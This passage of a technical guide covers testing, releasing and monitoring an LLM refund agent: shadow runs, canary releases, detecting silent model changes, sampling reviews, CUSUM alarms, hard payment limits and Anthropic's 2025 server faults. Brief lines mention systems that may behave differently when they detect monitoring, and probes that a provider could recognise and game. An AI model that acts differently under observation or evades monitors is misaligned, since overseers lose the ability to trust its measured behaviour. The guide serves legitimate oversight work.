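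Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. Results for authentication and database tasks were stable across models, while results for tasks that required structured output varied more. One function passed all its tests with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which they took as a hint of an unannounced change. With so few runs, the failure could equally have been due to chance.

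A regression set becomes less informative if engineers keep adjusting the prompt until the system passes. They should hold back some tasks and use them only for the final check.

### Running the new version beside the old one

In shadow running, the old agent keeps serving customers while the new one receives the same messages. Software records what the new agent would have done but does not carry it out. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running for high-risk uses, because an organisation can study errors before they affect anyone.

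*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured the benefit of shadow running for embodied agents, which control robots or simulated bodies. In each repetition of the experiment, shadow running found an average of 8 cases of unstable retries and 17 departures from policy that isolated tests had missed. The retry problems appeared only with live timing. These counts don't apply to the refund agent, but it also depends on how quickly its tools respond.

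During shadow running, the new refund agent can look up orders and search the policy, but its payments must go to a harmless substitute that is sometimes slow, as the real service is. Customers see only the old agent's messages, so if the new agent asks which colour arrived, nobody answers. The shop can therefore give the new agent the real conversation up to each customer message and compare only its next step with the old agent's.

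Another option is to let the new agent talk to customers but have staff approve each payment. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests shadow running or an approval step for agents that can change records, and just a small live release for agents that only read and summarise.

### Releasing to a small share of customers

Engineers call a small live release a canary release. It needs a rule for stopping and a named person with the authority to stop it. The shop might give the new agent a random 5% of customers for one day, or 1,000 sessions, and return to the old version if either of these happens:

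- The new agent commits any critical failure.
- The number of wrong refunds reaches 30.

If the new agent still pays the wrong amount in 2% of sessions, the shop should expect 20 wrong refunds in 1,000 sessions, and the count will reach 30 only about 2% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 4%, it will reach 30 about 96% of the time. The trial would then cause about 20 extra wrong refunds, compared with 400 extra on a day of full release. Someone still has to check the sessions for errors, which takes 50 hours by hand at three minutes per session.

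A fixed limit can mislead if customers' requests change. Suppose a sale brings in harder cases, and both the old and new agents now get 3% of refunds wrong. The new agent would reach 30 errors about half the time, despite being no worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that such comparisons often take place while live traffic is shifting. The shop should therefore grade a random sample of the old agent's sessions from the same hours and compare the new agent against those.

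A thousand sessions also provide almost no information about critical failures (see "What a test suite cannot cover"). If the shop edits the prompt during the trial, the edited agent is a new version and has to start the stages again.

Rolling back restores the old configuration but does not recover money already paid. Notes that the new agent saved about customers may also remain and influence the old agent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording the hashes of both versions, the start and end times, the amount of traffic, any alarms, the reason for a rollback and any steps taken to repair its effects. The shop can use this record to find the customers it needs to contact.

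### Changes made by the provider

The shop can reduce unannounced changes by requesting a dated model version instead of a general name, since companies often move general names to newer models by design. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. The paper examined nine companies that offer their own models. All nine provided dated or otherwise versioned names, but none published a way for outsiders to check that the model behind a name was the one described in its safety tests. Such checks are technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents.

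The 2023 debate over whether GPT-4 had got worse shows how hard it is to interpret a change in a model's behaviour. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions and found that accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. Critics replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the original test had used only primes. They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", so a change in the model's usual guess had looked like a loss of ability. This objection does not fully explain the 84% and 51% figures, which come from a revised test with both kinds of number. Both sides accepted that the model's behaviour had changed.

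Later researchers developed cheaper tests that ask only whether a hosted model has changed.

### Next-token probabilities as a fingerprint

Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with an answer. If the shop always sends the same prompt, these probabilities act as a fingerprint of the model. Training a model further usually alters all its weights, so even an unrelated prompt is likely to show a difference. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the single letter "x" as the prompt and asked for one token in reply. Longer prompts worked only slightly better.

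The probabilities vary a little even if the model stays the same, because of rounding and batching on the servers (see "Where variation arises inside the model and its servers"). The test therefore compares two groups of measurements:

1. The tester sends the prompt several times in each of two periods and records the logarithm of each token's probability.
2. For each token, the tester averages the values in each period and takes the difference, ignoring its sign.
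3. The average of these differences over all tokens is the test score.
4. The tester mixes all the measurements together, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the share of random divisions that score at least as high as the real one is the *p*-value.

Suppose one token's values are −1.02, −1.00 and −0.98 in the first week and −1.32, −1.30 and −1.28 in the second. The averages differ by 0.30. There are 20 ways to divide six values into two labelled groups of three, and only the real division and the same division with the weeks swapped give a difference that large, so the *p*-value is 10%. With ten equally well separated values in each week, it would be about 1 in 92,000. If the difference were due only to serving noise, the two weeks' values would overlap and many random divisions would give a difference at least as large as the real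 one.

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models, with other requests mixed in to create realistic noise. They compared it with two alternatives. In this table, an accuracy of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of one token after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
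| Model Equality Testing | The text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Algebra test | Scores on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |

The costs are for one sample of each prompt every hour at GPT-4.1's prices. One sample is too few for a test, so the shop would have to wait until it had collected enough. It could instead send 24 requests an hour for about $3.40 a year.

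Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 real endpoints (each being one model as offered by one provider) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. For each hour, they compared the 24 measurements before it with the 24 after it. They reported a change only if the score from this comparison was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes affected models with public weights.

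The researchers asked some of the providers about the earliest cases. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Since no provider confirmed a change, the evidence for the 37 is purely statistical. The strict rule makes false alarms unlikely but would miss many real changes. A score of 1.0 means token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of further training, but the alarm used on real endpoints was far less sensitive.

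### Tests that need only the output text

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that uses only the text of the answer.

One method of detecting unannounced changes uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's most likely output. At temperature zero, serving noise makes the model sometimes answer with one and sometimes with the other. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that the model gives the same answer every time. To find such prompts, the tester sends many very short ones three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. The tester then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference, and takes three new samples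 for each later check.

Three samples from an evenly tied prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time. If the shop uses five such prompts, the samples will agree on every prompt in only about one in 1,000 checks. On altered open models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest text-only alternative reached 0.88 and cost $67. The search found tied prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. It would find none on a fully deterministic server, but there the shop could compare answers exactly.

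In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. The hosting company Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model were going to a different model with 14 billion parameters. This is better confirmation than the earlier study obtained, but it covers only one of the eight changes.

A shop that buys access through a reseller may also want to check that it is getting the model it pays for. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for this. The tester asks the model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each one. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answer frequencies with those from a trusted endpoint. An audit costs between $0.003 and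 $0.048, or about $1 to $18 a year if run daily. Collecting the trusted reference takes 5,000 requests and costs up to $0.96. For the four models in the cost analysis, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct.

Log probability tracking is the cheapest of the three methods but works only if the provider returns probabilities. The tied-prompt method needs only text, but the tester has to search for new prompts whenever the model changes. The reseller test needs a trusted source for the same model. A shop that buys directly from the provider could instead use answers it collected on the day it last tested the agent in full, and the test would then detect changes.

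### What an alarm does not show

None of these tests measures whether refunds are being handled worse. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) monitored hosted models by comparing their answers to 800 short requests over time. When the system raised an alarm about the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware supplier. The change in the answers was measurable but not necessarily for the worse.

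Changing a model's settings can also cause alarms. Miao and colleagues changed only the system prompt or sampling settings. With moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case, their test raised an alarm in at least 99% of audits of one DeepSeek model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive, and minor changes caused alarms in at most 31% of its audits.

A test can also miss a change that matters. A probe that checks only the first token may not detect a new limit on the length of answers. If the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model, a one-letter prompt may not be among them. A provider could also recognise the probes and keep its answers to them constant.

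The shop can make its probe more relevant by using a decision the agent actually faces. For example, it could save a session at the point where the agent must either search the policy or pay the refund, and record how often the model chooses each. *AgentProv* (2026) uses probes of tool choice in this way. Their results appeared to stay the same when hidden prompts changed only the wording of answers, but to change when a provider substituted another model. Even so, if the agent searched first 85% of the time instead of 90%, the shop would not know from this how many refunds were wrong.

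### When to retest the refund agent

After an alarm, the shop can run a quick test of the agent itself. The sequential test from "Deciding how many runs a test needs" takes about 46 sessions if nothing is wrong and costs under £5. A full retest consists of the regression set, judged group by group, and 719 new sessions, enough to detect a fall in success from 93% to 90%. At 10p each, the sessions cost about £72 if the shop already has enough requests with checked answers. A workable rule would be:

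| What the shop observes | First step | Full retest? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider announces a new model, or the version name in the traces changes | Stay on the old version if the provider still offers it | Yes, before switching if possible |
| An alarm that lasts a day, with no explanation from the provider | Run the quick test at once | Yes, even if the agent passes |
| An alarm that lasts a day, and the provider confirms that only hardware or serving software changed | Run the quick test | Only if the agent does not pass |
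| An alarm that disappears within a day | Check a sample of sessions from that period | Only if failures were more common than usual |

An unexplained alarm needs a full retest because the quick test is designed to detect a ten-point fall. An agent whose success rate had dropped to 90% would pass the quick test about seven times in ten, even though 600 more customers a day would get a bad result. The rule is less strict for confirmed hardware changes because rounding differences mostly alter individual answers and hardly affected average accuracy in the experiments described earlier.

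If the agent passes, the shop should save the new fingerprint as its baseline so that the same change does not keep raising alarms. If it fails, the shop has to decide whether to keep the agent running (see "Responding when behaviour changes").

At the rate in the 189-endpoint study, this rule would lead to about one full retest a year. Some endpoints are much less stable. Leshin and colleagues found that nearly every new fingerprint of one model served by DeepInfra raised an alarm in November 2025. An alarm on such an endpoint carries almost no information, and the shop would do better to retest on a fixed schedule or move to another provider.

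## Monitoring live use and limiting the cost of failures

The shop has to look at live sessions to find out whether customers are getting the right refunds. It also has to decide how much harm the agent can do before anyone notices a fault.

### What to record

Pan and colleagues recommend a log that links each task and the system's configuration to the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the permissions that software checked, any human intervention, the effects outside the system and any recovery. The refund agent's trace already contains much of this. The rest is in the bank's payment records, the staff's corrections and the warehouse's notes on returned parcels. If all these records carry the same session number, the shop can connect a complaint to the run that caused it.

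The shop also needs to count all sessions, including the uneventful ones, to work out how common complaints are. Sixty complaints in a day is 3 per 1,000 sessions if the agent handled 20,000 sessions, but 6 per 1,000 if it handled 10,000.

### Signals and how they mislead

| Signal | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | Within seconds | The agent may recover from an error, and many wrong refunds cause none |
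| Number of steps | When the session ends | Hard cases take more steps, and an agent that skips a check takes fewer |
| Cost | The same day | It rises with prices and longer messages, and falls if the agent stops doing necessary work |
| Graded samples | One or two days | Samples are small and graders make mistakes |
| Complaints | Days or weeks | Customers who received too much rarely complain |
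| Reversals, such as staff corrections | Days or weeks | They cover only the errors that somebody noticed |
| Confirmed outcomes, such as a warehouse inspection | Weeks | Many cases never reach this stage |

Complaints are especially one-sided. Suppose half of the 400 daily wrong refunds are too high and a fifth of the underpaid customers complain. The shop then hears about 40 errors a day, all of them underpayments. If a new fault stops the agent from deducting the restocking fee, the number of wrong refunds will rise, but complaints may fall.

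Signals from the trace arrive sooner but are less informative about the result. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes agents that stop before a task is done, raise no error and answer fluently. It also reports that failing runs tend to be longer, so part of the apparent performance of some failure detectors comes from length alone. An alarm for long sessions would catch some of the refund agent's failures, but it would also flag many sessions in which the customer had a complicated order.

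An alarm tuned on one model may not work on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. One rule caught 6 of 18 conversations with drift on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma. Another rule, based on a signal that can be measured without knowing the correct answers, caught 11 of 18 on Llama and 16 of 18 on Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. The shop should recheck its alarm settings whenever it changes the agent's model.

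### Choosing which sessions to review

Staff can review only a small share of sessions. Suppose the model grader from the earlier example checks every trace before staff review any. It catches 90% of wrong refunds and wrongly flags 3% of other sessions. On an ordinary day it flags about 950 sessions, of which 360 contain a wrong refund. It passes the other 19,050, including 40 with a wrong refund.

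If staff review a random 1% of sessions, they see about 200 sessions and four wrong refunds. This gives a fair estimate of the overall rate of wrong refunds, but with a standard error of one percentage point. If they review 200 flagged sessions instead, they find about 76 wrong refunds, which gives engineers plenty to study. But they never see the 40 errors that the grader misses, and they won't notice a new fault if it causes only errors of that kind.

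The shop can do both. It reviews 1% of all sessions at random, plus a random 10% of the flagged ones. A flagged session can enter the review either way, so its chance of selection is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%. To estimate the total, the shop divides each wrong refund that staff find by the chance that they would have reviewed that session:

| Sessions | Chance of review | Wrong refunds found | Each stands for | Estimated total |
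|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10.9% | 37 | 9.2 | 339 |
| Not flagged | 1% | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The estimate is 439 wrong refunds in 20,000 sessions, or 2.2%. Without the weights, the shop would have counted 38 errors in about 290 reviews and concluded that 13% of refunds were wrong.

The 95 or so extra reviews cut the standard error from 1.0 to about 0.4 percentage points. Random sampling alone would need about 1,150 reviews to get the same precision, which would take staff 57 hours instead of 15. The estimate is still unstable, because each error found in an unflagged session adds half a percentage point. The weights are correct only if software picks the sessions at random and records each one's chance of selection. Sessions that staff choose on a hunch, or that customers complain about, have no known chance of selection, so they can't be included in the calculation.

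*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that uses a similar idea to build alarms. For each batch of live traffic, GLIDE uses a few human labels to correct many cheaper, automated ones.

### Why a daily test raises false alarms

Testing the 200 random reviews every day would cause frequent false alarms. Suppose the alarm is set at eight wrong refunds. If the true rate is 2%, 200 sessions will include eight or more on 4.9% of days. That is an ordinary false-alarm rate for a single test, but with daily testing the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 78%, and the shop can expect about 18 a year. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms may ignore the real one.

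Testing more often produces more false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined what he calls the industry's default method, which reruns a significance test on the most recent results each time a new one arrives. On simulated streams of 1,200 items in which nothing changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams built from one dataset and 67% of those built from another. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) finds the same weakness in several standard drift detectors. One of them, ADWIN, limits false alarms within a single window of data but not over the life of the monitor.

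The shop could raise the alarm level to 14 wrong refunds a day. False alarms would then come about once in 46 years, but the test would take a month on average to detect a doubling of the rate to 4%. It is slow because it considers each day's count separately. Ten, nine and eleven wrong refunds on three consecutive days would together be strong evidence that the rate had risen, but they would not trigger the alarm because no single day reaches 14.

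### The cumulative-sum method

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace both approaches to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's charts raised an alarm when the latest measurement fell outside set limits. E. S. Page later proposed adding up the evidence over time, in the cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM. For the refund agent, it works like this:

1. The shop chooses the normal rate of wrong refunds, 2%, and a worse rate that it wants to catch, 4%.
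2. The score starts at zero. Each reviewed session with a wrong refund adds ln(0.04/0.02), which is 0.693. Each session without one adds ln(0.96/0.98), which is −0.0206.
3. If the score falls below zero, the shop sets it back to zero.
4. If the score rises above a threshold *b*, the alarm sounds.

In symbols, with *ℓ*ₙ as the amount from step 2, the score after *n* reviews is

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *ℓ*ₙ)

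The amounts come from the same formula as in the sequential test described earlier, but monitoring continues indefinitely instead of ending when the agent passes. Without step 3, a good month would push the score far below zero, and the bad results from a new fault would have to cancel out all the good ones before the alarm could sound.

Halme and Koivunen show that, if nothing has changed, the average number of reviews before a false alarm is at least *e*^*b*, where *b* is the alarm threshold. A threshold of ln 20,000, or 9.90, therefore guarantees an average of at least 20,000 reviews before a false alarm, which is 100 days at 200 reviews a day.

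If the rate has risen to 4%, each review adds an average of 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079 to the score. To climb from zero to 9.90 takes about 1,250 reviews, or roughly six days. One such week might look like this, with the score updated once a day:

| Day after the rise | Wrong refunds in 200 reviews | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 9 | +2.30 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 6 | +0.16 | 3.33 |
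| 4 | 10 | +3.01 | 6.35 |
| 5 | 8 | +1.59 | 7.93 |
| 6 | 9 | +2.30 | 10.23 (alarm) |

No single day in this example stands out, but by the time the alarm sounds, the agent has issued about 2,500 more wrong refunds than usual. At £15 each, they cost £37,500 to correct.

In this example, the true average interval between false alarms is much longer than the guarantee requires. With a threshold of 9.90, it is about four million reviews, or 55 years. Halme and Koivunen note that users can find a tighter threshold by simulation. A threshold of about 4.7 gives a false alarm roughly every 20,000 reviews and catches the rise after about 500, or two and a half days, with 1,000 extra wrong refunds. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) presents the calculation that gave 1,250 as a floor for any detector. That floor strictly applies only as the interval between false alarms becomes very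 long, so the tuned version can do better here.

**Small and local faults.** A smaller rise in the error rate can do more damage in total because it takes longer to detect. If the rate goes from 2% to 3%, a CUSUM designed for that rise, with the threshold at ln 20,000, needs about 4,500 reviews, or 22 days, to raise an alarm. The agent issues only 200 extra wrong refunds a day, but about 4,500 accumulate before the alarm. The version designed for 4% would take even longer, because its score tends to fall whenever the true rate is below 2.9% and so rises only slowly at 3%.

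Faults that affect only one kind of request are easy to miss for the same reason. Suppose the wrong-refund rate jumps from 2% to 10% for customers who received the wrong item, who make up a tenth of the total. The overall rate rises only to 2.8%. A separate score for these requests would catch the jump after about 145 reviews of them, or about a week, even with the threshold raised to ln 200,000 to allow for ten such scores. In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fault confined to one topic, however much grading he used, but monitors that kept the topics separate did.

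Neither version helps with critical failures. At one in 100,000 sessions, a daily sample of 200 would include one about every 500 days.

### Alarms that stay valid however often the shop checks

The simplest version of CUSUM theory assumes that sessions are independent. Real sessions may not be, because a faulty order database can affect a whole morning's customers. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) used the betting idea introduced earlier to develop alarms that don't need this assumption.

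An alarm can track the combined money of imaginary gamblers who bet that wrong refunds have become more common. A new gambler joins with £1 at every review. Each wrong refund doubles everyone's money, and each reviewed session without one takes away about 2% of it. As long as the chance of a wrong refund is no more than 2%, the gamblers make no profit on average, so their combined money after *n* reviews averages at most £*n*. If the alarm sounds when they hold £20,000, a false alarm will therefore take at least 20,000 reviews on average.

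This argument assumes that the chance of an error at each review is at most 2%, whatever happened before. The chance may vary below that level, and the shop can check the total as often as it likes. CUSUM amounts to watching only the richest gambler, so with the same threshold the combined total always raises the alarm no later than CUSUM does. In the refund example, the combined total would take about 600 reviews, or three days, without any simulation.

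Shin and colleagues also describe a stricter guarantee, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. With this guarantee, the longer the monitor has been running when a fault begins, the longer it takes to detect the fault. For an agent that may run for years, the shop would probably do better to accept an occasional false alarm.

Even a valid alarm doesn't show what changed. If a hosted model grades the sessions, the alarm may be due to the provider updating that model rather than to a change in the agent. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of items that people have already graded and having the current grader regrade them at regular intervals. A change in the agent cannot affect these old items, so if their grades change, the grader has changed.

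He tested this with 200 such items, using one after every five live ones. When he gave the grader stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset, provided that it waited for up to 300 more items before attributing the change to the system. With 50 items used a quarter as often, and a synthetic change, it attributed the change to the system in most runs. The shop could do this by adding some old, hand-graded refund sessions to those its grader grades each day.

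### Limits outside the model

Even a well-tuned monitor needs some failures before it can raise an alarm. It limits how long a fault lasts, but not how much any one failure costs. A mistaken refund of £48,000 would add as much to the CUSUM score as one that was £4 short.

To bound each loss, the shop needs limits that the agent cannot change. A sentence in the prompt is not enough, because the model may misread it or lose it when it hands over work. Pan and colleagues advise describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". They want every consequential action to go through a separate checkpoint that the agent can't disable. For the refund agent, this could be the payment tool:

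| Limit | What it bounds | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above what the customer paid for the order | Loss on each order | A full refund to someone who should get none |
| Payment only to the account that placed the order | Payments to the wrong person | A wrong amount to the right person |
| Staff confirmation above £200 | Large single losses | Smaller errors, and large ones that staff approve by mistake |
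| At most £50,000 in refunds an hour | Total loss in an hour | A slow fault that stays under the limit |
| A 24-hour delay before the money leaves | Losses that somebody notices within a day | Faults that take longer to find |

The shop needs several of these limits because they cover different failures. With only a £200 cap, 20,000 faulty sessions could cost £4 million in a day. The hourly limit reduces that maximum to £1.2 million, however badly the model behaves. The £200 cap should apply to an order's total refunds, or the agent could refund £150 three times on the same order.

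The delay lets the shop reverse a payment, but it makes customers wait. It helps most with errors that an overnight check can find. If the shop relies on the CUSUM alarm alone, it can reverse only the last of the six days' payments. Some harm can't be reversed, such as showing one customer another's address, so the order-search tool should return personal details only after software has confirmed the customer's identity.

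These limits are conventional software, but they can still fail if somebody enters the wrong figure or gives the agent a second route to the bank. They also block some correct actions, such as a large refund late on a busy evening. The section "Responding when behaviour changes" describes real cases where such limits were missing.

### Runtime checks and their errors

Many wrong refunds break no fixed rule, so a runtime check estimates whether something is wrong with an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. The check might be a small statistical model or another language model. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single run, adding up how far the agent's behaviour departs from that of healthy runs. Its monitors learn only from successful runs.

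Unlike a refund cap, such a check has a substantial error rate of its own. Suppose one catches 80% of the refund agent's wrong payments and wrongly stops 2% of its other sessions. On an ordinary day:

| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 320 | 80 |
| No wrong refund | 392 | 19,208 |

Customers would receive 80 wrong refunds instead of 400. But more than half of the 712 stopped sessions would contain no wrong refund, and reviewing them all would take about 36 hours of staff time a day. If staff approved one in ten of the wrong refunds they reviewed, another 32 would get through. If the check ran on the agent's own model, it might also miss far more wrong refunds than it did in tests, for the reasons given in the section on agents that share a model.

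Pan and colleagues suggest matching the response to the severity of the risk. A slightly odd session might only trigger extra logging, while a more serious one could pause for human confirmation or have an action blocked. In the most severe cases, software could cut the agent off from its tools. They propose judging the arrangement by how many severe actions it misses, how much work its false alarms create, how quickly it detects and contains a failure, and what share of unsafe actions it stops before they take effect. The shop should measure these on live sessions, including a random sample of those the check let through.

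Qi and colleagues place safeguards at every stage of an agent's work, including filters on incoming text, checks on plans, and permissions for tools. Each added check may catch something the others miss, but it also stops some good sessions. If five checks each stopped a different 2% of good sessions, together they would stop 10% of them.

### What NIST found about monitoring in practice

Few organisations have all of this in place. For the NIST report AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' accounts of the obstacles at three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for NIST's AI consortium. NIST reports more than 250 attendees, but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the 87 papers in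 its literature review. The review covered papers released up to June 2025, so it misses most of the recent work on agents.

The report divides monitoring into six categories. This table applies them to the refund agent:

| Category | A question for the refund shop | Obstacles in the NIST report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are refunds still correct? | Few reliable correct answers to compare with, no agreed baselines, drift that is hard to detect |
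| Operational | Do the tools and servers respond in time? | Logs scattered across many systems, hidden labour costs |
| Human factors | Do customers understand the agent's messages? | Little knowledge of who the users are or what they intend |
| Security | Can somebody trick the agent into paying? | Systems that may behave differently when they detect monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the agent follow consumer law? | Complicated and changing rules |
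| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of customers fare worse? | No agreed measures, and harms too spread out for incident reports to show |

Human factors made up a larger share of the discussion among workshop participants than in the papers, while security received more attention in the papers. Operational and compliance monitoring received less attention in both. These counts show what people discussed, not which problems are most serious.

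Other obstacles applied to every category. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for what to measure and how, and could not easily reuse one system's measures on another. Companies also have little incentive to publish their incidents. Participants disagreed about how often to monitor and whether a schedule or particular events should trigger a new evaluation.

**Privacy.** Refund traces contain names, addresses and sometimes medical reasons for a return. Participants worried that monitoring could invade users' privacy. The report also cites a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help outsiders identify a user even without a name. The shop could replace names and addresses with codes before staff or an outside grader see a trace. The same name should always get the same code, so that reviewers can still spot a payment that went to another customer. The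 shop could also delete most traces after a few weeks and keep the sampled ones longer.

**Cost.** Participants cited the price of computing and of people who understand the results. For the refund shop, people cost far more. The 290 or so daily reviews in the combined sample take about 15 hours. Li puts one judgement at $0.00156 for his stronger grader and $0.000195 for the cheaper one, or about $31 and $4 for 20,000 sessions. His items were short. Long agent traces would cost more to grade, but probably still much less than staff time. The shop could sensibly have models read every session and staff review the random sample to check how far it can trust the models.

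**Missing ground truth.** Correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. The shop can sometimes get them by waiting. Suppose the warehouse inspects every returned parcel two weeks after the refund and can tell whether the amount was right. The shop would then have 20,000 checked sessions a day instead of 200, and the CUSUM alarm would need only about 90 minutes' worth of them. But the results would arrive two weeks late, so the alarm would come after about 5,600 extra wrong refunds. The small daily sample would have raised it after 2,500, even with tired reviewers and imperfect graders.

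## Responding when behaviour changes

After an alarm, the shop knows only that wrong refunds seem to have become more common. It still has to find out whether the rise is real, what caused it and which customers lost money.

### From the alarm to a repaired agent

Suppose most of the recent errors involve customers who received the wrong item. These requests make up a tenth of the total, and normally 2% of them end in a wrong refund. The shop could respond like this:

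1. **Check that the rise is not chance.** Staff grade 100 new wrong-item sessions. They can't reuse the sessions that set off the alarm, because a run of bad luck is exactly what sets off a false one. If the rate is still 2%, five or more errors will appear about 5% of the time. If it has risen to 10%, they will appear 98% of the time.
2. **Limit the harm.** The shop can pass all wrong-item requests to staff, or hold the payments for longer. If this is cheap, it should not wait for the result of step 1.
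3. **Reproduce the failure from the trace.** Unless the server is deterministic, this may take many runs. A failure that occurs in 10% of runs has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30.
4. **Separate the possible causes.** Engineers restore one dependency at a time to its earlier state and rerun the test.
5. **Roll back.** The shop returns to the last configuration that worked and measures the error rate again.
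6. **Add a test.** It should fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. A test that passes on both would not have caught the fault.
7. **Check past sessions.** The search should start from the day the cause appeared, which may be weeks before the alarm.

If the shop changed something that week, it may do better to save the traces, roll back at once and look for the cause afterwards, because at a 10% error rate the fault causes 160 extra wrong refunds a day, which cost £2,400 to put right.

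Step 4 is often the hardest. Suppose the model version, the prompt and the policy index all changed in the fortnight before the alarm. Engineers run 200 wrong-item requests on each of five configurations, mixing the runs together so that a change at the provider affects all five alike:

| Configuration | Wrong refunds in 200 sessions |
|---|---|
| All three new | 21 |
| Old model, the rest new | 19 |
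| Old prompt, the rest new | 20 |
| Old policy index, the rest new | 5 |
| All three old | 4 |

The new index is the likely cause. But this method can mislead when changes interact. If the new index and the new prompt can each cause the error separately, reverting only one will not fix it, so neither will appear to be the cause. If the error occurs only when both are present, reverting either will fix it, so each will appear to be the cause. Testing all eight combinations of the three changes would show which of them cause the error, and would take 1,600 runs and cost £160.

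### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults on Anthropic's servers made its Claude models give worse answers. The fullest account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests by mistake to servers set up for a coming version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, which misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

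About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", meaning that a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Misrouting was rare for customers who reached the model through Amazon, where it peaked at 0.18% of messages, or Google, where it stayed below 0.0004%.

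The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight.

The third fault was in the step that chooses the next token. Claude draws each token at random from the most likely ones, typically those whose probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%. Anthropic used an approximate method to find these tokens quickly, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could even drop the most likely token. After "Your refund is", the refund agent had a 73% chance of choosing "approved" and a 27% chance of choosing "pending".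 Whenever the software dropped "approved", the agent would tell the customer that the refund was pending.

An earlier workaround had hidden this fault. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that the most likely token sometimes vanished at temperature zero. They later traced that problem to a rounding mismatch. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, moved some operations to 32 bits, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most likely. In late August 2025, engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. Removing it exposed the error in the approximate method.

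Anthropic confirmed the third fault in Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. The fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

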